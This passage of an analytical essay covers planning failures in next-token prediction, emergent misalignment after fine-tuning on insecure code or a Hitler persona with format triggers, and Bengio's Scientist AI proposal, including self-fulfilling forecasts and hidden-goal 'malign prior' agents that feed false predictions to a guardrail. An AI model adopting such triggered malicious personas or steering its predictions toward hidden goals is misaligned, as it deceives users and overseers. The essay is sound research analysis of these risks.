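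Neither study tested a description that states the writer's goal. A network that predicts text better than the counts do may have learned something about goals, or only more complicated surface patterns. To tell these apart, we need a task where we know which tokens depend on the goal.

### A path with one hard step

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed such a task using a *path-star graph*, in which several arms of equal length extend from a start node. The network receives the edges in random order, followed by the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. For example, if the edges are 4→7, 9→2, 9→4 and 2→5, the start is 9 and the goal is 7, the answer is 9, 4, 7.

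These answers have a short goal-based description. The goal is to get from start to finish using the list of edges as a map, and a simple planner can do this by tracing the edges back from the finish and reversing the result. During training, however, the network receives the correct earlier nodes whenever it predicts the next one, a method called *teacher forcing*. It therefore needs the goal only to choose the first node after the start, because it can find every later node on that arm by looking up the previous node in the list and copying its neighbor.

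For each size of graph, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three networks on 200,000 examples. Two were transformers (a small one and the pretrained GPT-2 Large), and the third was Mamba, which has a different design. The table shows how often each network found the whole path in new graphs of the same size. The last column is my calculation of how many nodes the copying rule would get right under teacher forcing if it guessed the first step.

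| Arms | Nodes per path | Nodes in graph | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | Nodes right by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% | 90% |
| 2 | 20 | 39 | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 97.5% |
| 5 | 5 | 21 | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% | 84% |
| 10 | 5 | 41 | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% | 82% |
| 20 | 5 | 81 | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 81% |

The networks did no better than choosing an arm at random. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the networks followed its arm to the end at least 95.9% of the time on all but the largest graphs, whether or not that arm led to the goal. The networks had fitted their training examples on these graphs perfectly, so they must have memorized the first steps.

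On two-arm graphs with 20 nodes per path, the copying rule gets 97.5% of the nodes right but misses the goal half the time. Its log loss is one bit per path, or 0.05 bits per node. Suppose the goal-based description takes 1,000 bits more to state. Counting log loss, the two descriptions are equally long after 1,000 graphs, and after 200,000 the goal-based one is 199,000 bits shorter. Memorizing the first steps does not reduce this difference, because each bit of log loss saved takes one bit of memory. The goal-based description was therefore much the shorter one for the training data, yet the networks failed to learn it.

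### Why training missed the short rule

Bachmann and Nagarajan explain the failure as a search problem. Once a network has learned to copy, it can learn to use the goal only from predicting the first step. To get that step right, it must trace several edges in a row, and one wrong operation leaves its prediction no better than chance. If the trace takes five operations and each has ten candidates, there are 100,000 combinations, and only the correct one improves the prediction.

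They note that the search becomes much easier if the learner expects every operation to be the same, because it then has only ten candidates to try. A simplicity-weighted prior favors such repetition, since "repeat this operation" takes barely more bits than the operation itself. Under such a prior, tracing the path back from the goal would be a likely hypothesis from the start, but the networks apparently had no comparable preference.

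Further tests support this explanation. When GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first step, it still did no better than chance, so the step is hard even when the network can't rely on copying. When the networks had to write the path backward from the goal, they got more than 96% of paths right on all but the largest graphs, and GPT-2 Large succeeded on those too. In another version, the experimenters hid all the earlier nodes of the answer during training. GPT-2 Large then found at least 97.8% of paths on four of six kinds of graph, but none on graphs with 20 arms or 20 nodes per path, and the smaller networks mostly failed.

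In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) disputes the broader conclusion that next-token prediction is unsuited to planning. Small changes to standard training made the task learnable on small graphs, such as hiding or replacing some of the earlier nodes at random, or training the network to rank the remaining nodes of the path above all others. According to Frydenlund, hiding nodes helps because the network must then bridge two or three edges at once, which is part of the search it needs for the first step. It can learn the full search in pieces, and each piece improves its predictions.

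In Frydenlund's experiments, models still failed the unmodified task, even on nine-node graphs with 100 million training examples. The changes also helped less as the graphs grew. I think these results refute the claim that teacher forcing prevents planning, but support the view that training needs a path of small improvements. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also attributes the failure to optimization, because more data does not fix it and a transformer can learn the solution under a slightly different objective.

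Other fixes also require the network to look beyond the next token. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserts later nodes of the path into the training text as subgoals, without changing the network's design. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains networks to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports success rates close to 100% on all the path-star graphs tested. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), networks that predicted several tokens at once solved the task, while ordinary ones failed. They also did better on a branching tree, where no step can be solved just by copying a neighbor.

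Not all alternatives work reliably. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tests networks that fill in hidden tokens without having to work from left to right. On graphs with five arms and five nodes per path, some training runs found the solution while others stalled. The ordinary network's accuracy stayed at one in five.

It is unclear whether ordinary text causes similar failures. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a novelist may have to plan how a conflict resolves before writing its beginning, while a network trained on novels can learn to predict the resolution from the earlier chapters. They did not test this, and Frydenlund considers the conjecture unfounded or at least extremely limited.

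### Small advantages over many words

Supporters of surface descriptions can point out that surface descriptions predict most words as well as goals would. But the two kinds of description can still differ substantially in probability, because description length depends on the total difference between them, however rarely they disagree.

Suppose a goal-based description of a body of text takes 100,000 bits more to state than the best surface description, but saves an average of 0.01 bits per word. The total lengths are equal after 100,000 / 0.01 = 10 million words, or about 100 long novels. After that, every further 100 words save another bit on average, which doubles the odds in favor of the goal-based description.

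| Words | Bits saved on the text | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 2^90,000 to 1 for the surface description |
| 10 million | 100,000 | Even |
| 10,001,000 | 100,010 | 1,024 to 1 for the goal-based description |
| 11 million | 110,000 | 2^10,000 to 1 for the goal-based description |

The two descriptions can be equally accurate even when the goal-based one has this advantage. For one word in every hundred, the surface description might give the correct word a probability of 1/2 while the goal-based description gives it a probability of 1. If they predict all the other words equally well, the goal-based description saves an average of 0.01 bits per word. Their accuracy is still identical if both rank the correct word first in those cases. But an exact Bayesian predictor would move almost all of its weight to the goal-based description soon after 10 million words.

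The figures of 100,000 bits and 0.01 bits are invented, and nobody seems to have measured either for human writing. By the same calculation, if the surface description is more accurate, as with Maia's predictions of chess moves, more data increases its lead.

### When the surface description grows

The calculation assumes that the surface description keeps losing 0.01 bits per word. But rules can be added to the surface description as more text arrives, and each new rule is worth including once it saves more bits than it takes to state. The goal-based description must therefore beat the best surface description at each amount of data, which may be one that was too long to be worthwhile with less data.

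Suppose the surface description can include a table of special cases. With a table of 1,000 bits, it loses 0.01 bits per word compared with the goal-based description, and each doubling of the table halves this loss. For N words, a table of s bits adds

s + 10N/s

bits in total, which is lowest when s = √(10N). If the goal-based description takes 100,000 bits more than the surface description without its table, the two now break even at 250 million words instead of 10 million. By then, the best table has 50,000 bits and the remaining loss is only 0.0002 bits per word, so it takes 5,000 more words to double the odds.

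If a table of fewer than 100,000 bits could close the gap completely, the goal-based description would never become the shorter one. If the table needed 200,000 bits, the goal-based description would become the shorter one at 10 million words, but it would never be shorter by more than 100,000 bits.

The path-star task shows both possibilities. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that, with enough examples, a network could memorize every possible order of the edges and the position of the correct first node in each. A nine-node graph has eight edges, which can appear in 8! = 40,320 orders. A table with one bit for each order would solve every puzzle on that graph without tracing a path, so the 1,000-bit goal-based description could save at most 39,320 bits. A graph with five arms and 21 nodes has 20 edges, which can appear in more than 10^18 orders, so a table covering them all would be unrealistically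 large.

Text lies between these cases. Liu and colleagues varied the size of their text collection by a factor of 256 and found that the benefit of adding counts to a network rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the collection's size. Their index takes seven bytes per token, so stating it in advance would take an enormous number of bits. But a predictor can build up the counts as it processes the collection, which requires only a short program, though its log loss is higher on unfamiliar contexts. A goal-based description has to keep an advantage over a counter that stores counts from all the text processed so far. This is most plausible where the same goal leads to new sequences of words, since the counter has no earlier occurrences of them to look up.

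### Exact inference and trained networks

An exact Bayesian predictor keeps every hypothesis and updates its weight after each word, so it can switch to a goal-based description that had very little weight for the first 10 million words. A neural network has only one set of parameters at a time, and training changes them in small steps that reduce the average loss on recent examples. The network may never learn a description that would predict better, either because no sequence of small improvements leads to it or because running it takes more computation than the network has for each token.

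The small size of the advantage is probably not the main obstacle, because small steps in a consistent direction add up. In the path-star task with five arms, using the goal would have saved 2.3 bits per path, or 0.46 bits per node. The saving per node is 46 times the advantage calculated for text, yet the model did not learn to use the goal.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how long a chain of steps networks can discover. The researchers trained networks to predict only the first node, without writing out any reasoning, and counted a length as discovered if the network did detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters reached three steps. It failed at four, which corresponds to the five-node paths in Bachmann and Nagarajan's smallest graphs, so the two results agree. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B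 reached five after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, which could be tested only with examples in the prompt, reached seven.

The networks could solve longer puzzles than they could learn from directly. Large models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but models trained on five steps could then solve all three lengths. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which small networks learned to solve at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard puzzles. When models learned to write out the path back from the goal before answering, they solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates.

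These results make it risky to assume that a network has learned the shortest description of its training data. Whether it finds that description can depend on the order of the examples and on which steps training rewards. But the networks trained on these puzzles had to learn a search procedure, while a language model may already have learned descriptions of many human goals from its training text. Fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) might then only have to select one of those descriptions.

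## Fine-tuned language models: one character or many narrow rules

Fine-tuning takes a network already pretrained on an enormous amount of text and trains it further, usually on prompts paired with the answers it should learn to give. If the pretraining text taught the network about many kinds of people, a few thousand examples of one person's actions might lead it to imitate the whole person, or might teach it only those actions.

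Jan Betley and colleagues came across the first outcome by accident and reported it in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with Python code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without warning the user. The models then also misbehaved on questions unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance.

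The team also trained models on two control datasets. One answered the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the team hypothesized that a request for a class explains why the assistant would write insecure code without having bad intentions.

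In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment with four model families. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the alignment of the models' answers, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

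### An author or a rule about code

The descriptions "write insecure code" and "answer like someone who wants to harm the user" predict the 6,000 training answers about equally well. They predict different answers to other kinds of questions, but the training data contain none of those. A predictor whose prior favors simpler descriptions would therefore have to choose between these two by length. One explanation of the models' behavior, which Nadaf calls the inference account, is that the network treats the bad code as evidence about its author and revises its picture of that author for every topic. The rival accumulation account is that training changes whatever helps with the narrow task, and some of these changes happen to affect other behavior.

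Something like the first process may occur within a single conversation. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measured a model's surprise at text in the voice of a particular character. Surprise started much higher without a prompt introducing the character than with one, then fell toward the prompted level over several dozen tokens. The paper speculates that the model was updating its beliefs about who was speaking.

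A dataset that Dubiński and colleagues used shows how naming a character can take fewer bits than listing its answers. In 90 examples, the assistant answers questions as Adolf Hitler might have, for instance by naming Wagner as its favorite composer. If each answer takes 5 bits to state separately, all 90 take 450. Naming one person out of a million takes 20 bits, and a network that has learned his biography can then predict most of the answers. The 90 examples shared an unusual format, and the dataset also included 3,000 harmless examples without it. When a question used the unusual format, GPT-4.1 trained on this dataset gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

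Most of this saving depends on pretraining. A network that had not been trained on text about Hitler would have to store his answers one by one. Comparing a character with a set of rules therefore means comparing how many bits each adds to what the network already contains, as in any prior over theories that can reuse existing parts.

Insecure code is a harder case because pretraining covers security flaws as well as malicious people. The narrow rule "write insecure code" is therefore a short instruction, as is an instruction to act like a malicious person. We can't tell from the compression argument which is shorter for a particular network.

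### Measuring narrow and general solutions

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues made the effect easier to study by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They could produce it with a *rank-one adapter*, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds the product of one column and one row of numbers to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 numbers, or about 164,000 bits at 16 bits each, compared with 420 million bits for the matrix itself. The adapter's size is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to add the broad misbehavior to the original model.

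*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) compares the loss, parameter norm and stability of a general solution with those of a narrow one, which misbehaves only in the training domain. Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), summarize that paper's conclusion as a claim that broad misalignment is easier to induce than task-specific misalignment.

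Each of the three measures corresponds to part of a description's length. Loss on the training data is L(D|H). The *parameter norm* of a solution, the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes, can stand in for L(H). Suppose we expect each change to follow a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. Then a solution with norm n takes

n² / (2σ² ln 2)

more bits than no change at all, so doubling the norm quadruples the cost. Stability matters because if small disturbances barely affect the loss, we can round the parameters and state them with fewer digits.

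Norm is only a rough substitute for description length, partly because the result depends on σ. If two solutions have squared norms of 4 and 16, the smaller one's description is 866 bits shorter when σ is 0.1 but only 9 bits shorter when σ is 1. Weights with different norms can also compute the same function. Two weights of 1 in a row multiply their input by 1, and so do weights of 10 and 0.1, but the squared norms are 2 and about 100. Norm also doesn't reflect regularity in the weights. Adding 0.01 to each of a million weights takes one line to describe, while a million unrelated changes of about that size take millions of bits, although the norm is similar.

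If a preference for small changes caused misbehavior to spread, a stronger preference should make it spread further. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice there and elsewhere. After each rate was converted to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1), the two rates rose together along nearly straight lines. The slope measures how much the behavior spreads as the model learns it. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, *weight decay*, which penalizes a large norm, changed the slopes by at most 0.13. Restricting the rank of the update had a similarly small effect.

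This result counts against the idea that norm drives the spread, but it doesn't refute it. The penalties may have been too weak, and weight decay in full fine-tuning usually pulls parameters toward zero instead of toward their pretrained values, so it doesn't directly penalize how far fine-tuning moves them.

The choice of layers made a larger difference. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers on medical advice, the slope for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63, compared with 0.37 when they trained only the last three. Suppose 16% of do-it-yourself answers are unsafe when half of the medical answers are. When 84% of medical answers are unsafe, 36% of do-it-yourself answers would be unsafe under the first slope and 26% under the second. Which solution is easier to learn therefore depends on which parts of the network can change, much as the length of a program depends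 on the language it is written in.

### Characters inside the network

Several groups have looked inside networks for signs of a character. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a tool that separates GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, and searched for those that became more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly, which they called "toxic persona", also responded to quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Several others responded to sarcasm. Amplifying the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

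Wang and colleagues suggest that a network learns various personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning amplifies those that make the bad answers more probable, because this reduces the loss. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which scores each answer instead of providing one to copy. The broad behavior seems easy to specify, since a score carries little information. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar persona features in four open models and linked them to web documents with stories about villains and domination.

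Nadaf measured such a structure before any harmful fine-tuning by giving a Qwen model the same answers twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. The differences shared a component across four unrelated domains. Removing that component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same rank left them at 27.5%.

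With the character blocked, the network did not learn the narrow rule instead, and its bad advice disappeared even in the training domain. This fits the view that the network fit the training data by using the character, but Nadaf cautions that blocking the character may have left the network unable to represent any bad adviser. Nadaf's results also complicate the link between stability and description length. The shared core of the weight changes had about seven times the curvature of a random one, so stating its parameters would require finer rounding and roughly 1.4 more bits per direction. All of these measurements come from one model.

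If fine-tuning mostly selects an existing character, a little further training may undo the selection. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model recovered even faster, after about 40 examples of safe financial advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the team made the lengths similar. They also found that the sudden changes in adapter weights that Turner's group had reported did not consistently accompany misalignment.

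### When the data pay for a condition

A character that applies everywhere has the advantage only while nothing in the data contradicts it. Suppose the condition "only when writing code" takes 30 bits to state and saves 2 bits on every ordinary helpful answer. Fifteen such answers then save as many bits as the condition takes to state.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When an instruction asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%. The questions still had nothing to do with code, so the models had learned something broader than a rule about programming, but how often it showed depended on the context.

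Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that contained fish were poisonous, and the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A rule about recipe ingredients would not explain those misaligned answers.

The condition that triggers a trained character can itself be a surface pattern. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the Hitler examples, to give the models a reason for the odd answers. Without an instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. Yet "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made them do so, although it means the opposite of the training instruction. Shared words evidently mattered more than meaning,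 as they do in an n-gram model, though the results varied widely between training runs.

The control in which users requested insecure code for a class also looks weaker than it first did. GPT-4.1 trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompts resembled the class requests, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o. Nadaf's Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4.5–8.0% of the time after training on the class version, compared with 1.8–5.2% after training on the original insecure code. At the first training step, the original data pushed the model more strongly toward misaligned answers, but the difference was only about 7% of the push that both datasets shared. If the network were simply inferring the author's intentions, the class request should have made a larger difference.

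### Similarity, tone, damage and goals

Li and colleagues attribute the spread of misbehavior to similarity between prompts and the training data. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far 822 prompts were from the training data. The fine-tuned model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting advice as code without changing its content also reduced misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. These results are hard to reconcile with a character that appears in every context, but they are consistent with one that appears mainly in familiar contexts. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the misbehavior is too coherent and persistent across tasks to be a collection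 of isolated errors.

A general tone could also be coherent without any model of an author. Mukherjee and colleagues found that excessive flattery occurred at nearly the same rate in new domains as in the training domain, whichever layers they trained. The rule "agree with the user" is enough to describe this. Li and colleagues also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. An earlier experimenter had found that this dataset caused misalignment. The change it made inside a Qwen model pointed in almost the same direction as the change from bad medical advice, with a cosine similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. Someone can have odd taste in music without wanting to hurt anybody, so the common element may be closer to "give the answer a good assistant wouldn't".

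Harmful datasets do not all seem to produce the same character. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. One model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the internal direction that Li and colleagues had extracted from an insecure-code model raised that rate to 15.3%, whereas removing the direction extracted from the medical model itself lowered it to 1.3%.

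*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to erosion of the model's safety training, which can't be the whole explanation because Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in a version of GPT-4o without safety training. Costa and Vicente propose a different kind of damage. They had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. After training on insecure code, it also became less consistent when it answered the same question again as the same person. Costa and Vicente conclude that the model's ability to represent different people may deteriorate while it shifts toward a darker character.

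A description of a stable character, such as "answers like a sarcastic villain", specifies a manner, while a goal-based description needs an outcome that the actor would pursue by different means in different circumstances. Suppose a user is building a decoy computer to attract hackers and needs it to have a security flaw. A model with the goal of harming the user would write secure code, while one with a habit of writing insecure code would include the flaw and so help. The standard questions can't distinguish between these two models, but the answers do show that an observer who expected malice every time would often be wrong. Even on the eight selected questions, four out of five answers in Betley's experiment were not misaligned.

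## The Scientist AI proposal and its prior over theories

Language models learn to write by imitating people, so they may also take on people's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain what people write instead of imitating it and is meant to have no goals of its own. It would answer questions with probabilities, such as the chance that an action proposed by another AI will cause harm. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI.

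The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects and weights them by Bayes's rule, starting from a prior that favors simpler theories. A neural network called the inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories according to their weight.

Much of the data would be text that people wrote. If goals shorten the description of what people do, the best theories will describe people as having goals and include a planner that predicts how they pursue them. The proposal therefore depends on whether a system can contain such theories without acting on the goals in them.

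### Records of what people wrote

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first converting the training data into two kinds of record. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication record gives what someone wrote, with the source and date. Most text becomes a communication record. One of the paper's examples is a record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, and this record is true even though the claim is false.

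Suppose the owner of a used car advertises that it has never been in an accident. Suppose also that 20% of such cars have been in one, and that 90% of owners of undamaged cars make this claim, compared with 50% of owners of damaged cars. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.72/0.82, or 88%. So many owners of damaged cars make the claim because they want to sell. A language model trained on these advertisements learns to write them, while the Scientist AI would consider the owners' wish to sell when judging how far to trust them.

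To encourage this, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "x is true" as a possible cause of the claim whenever someone claims x. It should also learn other causes, such as the writer's intentions. Users can then ask whether x is true instead of what a person would say about it. But the records still contain everything needed to imitate people. The 2026 paper points out that one could recover ordinary next-word predictions by asking, for each possible next word, how likely the text is to continue with it.

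The proposal also assumes that facts will be central to the most probable theories because facts compress the data. If a chemical compound has a certain property, this one fact can explain what many authors write about it in different languages and decades. A theory without this fact would need a separate explanation for each context. Whiten made the same kind of argument when he counted the links that a single mental state saves.

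However, if a thousand people repeat a myth x, "most people believe x" explains their statements in about as many bits as "x is true". Only evidence that doesn't depend on what people believe can separate the two. Suppose ten measurements all agree with x, and each had a 90% chance of doing so if x is true and a 50% chance if it is merely popular. Together they favor the fact by about 360 to 1. The assumption is therefore more plausible for chemistry than for a stranger's motives, which nobody can measure directly. Bengio and colleagues call it a premise that experiments would have to support.

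### Predicting agents and being one

The 2026 paper distinguishes honestly predicting what agents will do from making predictions to influence what happens. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the proposal, Bengio compares the honest predictor to a simulator of the laws of physics, which do not favor one state of the world over another. Such a simulator could contain people with strong preferences and predict what they do.

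Accuracy alone does not guarantee this kind of neutrality, because some predictions are self-fulfilling. In one of the 2026 paper's examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and any forecast between 25% and 75% that it will go up turns out to be correct. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 10 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above 10. All its forecasts would be correct, and the number would drift toward 10.

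Bengio and colleagues therefore restrict how training chooses among predictors. The data stay fixed during training, and no predictor gains or loses because of what its answers would cause after release. They also give a mathematical condition: swapping futures that are equally likely beforehand must not change the predictor's answers. In the example, up and down are mirror images around zero. If the predictor forecasts 75% at 5, it must forecast 25% at −5, so it can't push the number toward 10 from both places. But it could still push the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

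The exact posterior always satisfies the condition because it depends only on the prior and the data. A partly trained network can violate it by making lopsided errors, so the paper imposes the condition on the training process rather than on every intermediate network. The paper also requires the predictor to keep no memory between questions, which makes it harder for the predictor to carry out a plan over many answers.

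Someone could still use the predictor as part of an agent. Adding a short rule that plays the top-rated move turned Ruoss and colleagues' chess predictor into a strong player. Bengio and colleagues accept that a system built around their predictor may be an agent. They want the system's goals to appear in separate code that people can inspect, and they want a *guardrail* to block any output that would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. The essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that no theorem about training can stop people from adding other code, so this part of the safety case depends on governance.

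### Ten extra bits

A theory might explain the data and also contain a hidden goal that influences the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that such theories should have little weight, for two reasons. First, the hidden goal makes the theory longer, which lowers its prior probability. Just ten extra bits of "agentic instructions" divide that probability by 2^10 = 1,024, and they expect elaborate agentic behavior to take many more bits. Second, the extra instructions may make the theory's predictions worse, and the network has limited computing power, so any computing power used on a hidden plan leaves less for predicting the data.

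To test the first reason, we can count the bits an agent adds to a theory that already explains people. Suppose the planner takes 2,000 bits, as in the maze, and each writer adds 20 bits to specify her goal and 30 to specify which texts it affects and how. Suppose also that knowing a writer's goal saves 0.01 bits per word. A writer with 10,000 words then saves 100 bits and adds 50, for a net saving of 50, so forty such writers offset the planner. After that, the odds change as follows.

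| Addition to a theory that has a planner | Bits added | Bits saved on the data | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of a writer with 10,000 words | 50 | 100 | 10^15 to 1 for |
| Goal of a writer with 1,000 words | 50 | 10 | 10^12 to 1 against |
| Hidden goal with no effect on the data | 50 | 0 | 10^15 to 1 against |
| Hidden goal that adds 100 bits of errors | 50 | −100 | 10^45 to 1 against |

The figures are invented, but they illustrate that a simplicity-weighted prior favors a goal that saves more bits than it adds, and does not penalize a theory merely for including agents. The best theory would assign individual goals to people who wrote a lot and common goals, such as wanting to sell a car, to the rest.

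They also suggest that a hidden goal may not need many more than ten bits. A theory of human writing already includes a planner and a large collection of human goals, including gaining power and deceiving rivals. Picking one of 1,024 goals from this collection takes ten bits, and the only other addition is a link between the goal and the system's answers. This short addition can produce elaborate behavior because the theory already contains the planner and the goals.

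The second reason is also weaker for a goal that stays inactive. A theory might predict honestly until a question matters to the hidden agent. It would need extra bits to specify when to stop predicting honestly, but it would predict the training data as well as the honest theory does. More data of the same kind would then leave the odds between the two theories unchanged, just as more data could not separate Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs from sensible ones. The penalty for wasted computation would remain only if the system spent computation on the goal while the goal was inactive.

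The factor of 1,024 applies to a single theory, but hidden goals can take many forms. There are 1,024 possible ten-bit additions, so if each has 1/1,024 of the honest theory's weight, together they have as much weight as the honest theory. Presumably most of these additions would not encode working goals. If one in a hundred did, theories with ten-bit hidden goals would have about 1% of the honest theory's weight in total.

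Because the system averages over theories, theories with hidden goals that have a total weight of 1% can move an answer by at most about one percentage point. Suppose the honest theory gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, and the theories with hidden goals all give it zero. The average is still 49.5%, so any sensible guardrail would block the action. It is easier for these theories to get a safe action blocked. If the honest theory puts the chance of harm at 0.1% and the others put it at 100%, the average is 1.1%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

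The compression argument thus supports the claim that good theories of human writing will contain agents, but it does not imply that the predictor will pursue those agents' goals. The car owner's goal helps predict her advertisement, but linking that goal to the answers the system gives its users would not help predict the data.

### Agents inside the universal prior

A 2016 argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, avoids the ten-bit penalty. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later expanded it with examples. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, covers every program. Some short programs simulate universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in some of these. The program doesn't have to specify the beings' goals, because those goals arise from the laws of their universe.

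Suppose such beings work out that people elsewhere use the universal prior to make important decisions. They could write predictions of those people's data in an easily located part of their own universe. A program that simulates their universe and reads out that part would then predict the data well and gain weight in the posterior. Once people relied on that program for a decision the beings cared about, the beings could write a false prediction.

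The honest theory also has to specify where in our universe the data come from. Suppose it takes 500 bits to describe the laws of physics and another 400 to locate our data. If the other universe's laws also take 500 bits, but locating the beings' messages takes only 350, the theory with the hidden agents is 50 bits shorter, which makes it about 10^15 times as probable. These numbers are invented too, and either theory could turn out to be shorter. The penalty for adding an agent to the honest theory doesn't determine which one is, because the theory with the hidden agents is a separate theory, not an extension of the honest one.

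One objection is that the beings must understand the prior well enough to influence it, while the people using it must lack the computing power to notice and correct for that influence. In *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one side says the argument works only if there is a gap between the power needed to use the prior and the power needed to understand it well enough to control it. The other side replies that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. A prior that also penalizes running time, like the speed prior, would count heavily against simulating a universe. The Scientist AI would similarly disfavor such simulations, because a network with limited computing power has to be able to use its theories.

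Such theories would be hard to exclude by restricting which kinds of theory are allowed. Bengio and colleagues let theories include computer code of any length, so that at least one theory can be correct. According to *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an earlier bound by Bengio and collaborators on the probability of harm guarantees nothing if the true theory is missing. Narrowing the set of theories would leave less room for Christiano's hidden agents but make it more likely that the true theory is missing.

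### The reply on hidden strategic actors

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues replied to the worry that the posterior might explain the data as the work of a hidden strategic actor. They say a posterior can include a model of a malicious agent without being one, because it has no objective for its own answers. If the malicious-agent explanation dominated, users could discover it by asking the system to explain the data. The system would also assign high probability to the harm the agent would do, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

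This reply works well for an agent that is part of the world. If the evidence suggests that a company is secretly planning a fraud, a theory that includes the plan will predict the victims' losses. The reply works less well for Christiano's agents, who write the predictions themselves. When someone asks whether an action is harmful, their theory gives whatever answer they chose, and it may also give an innocent explanation if they anticipated the question.

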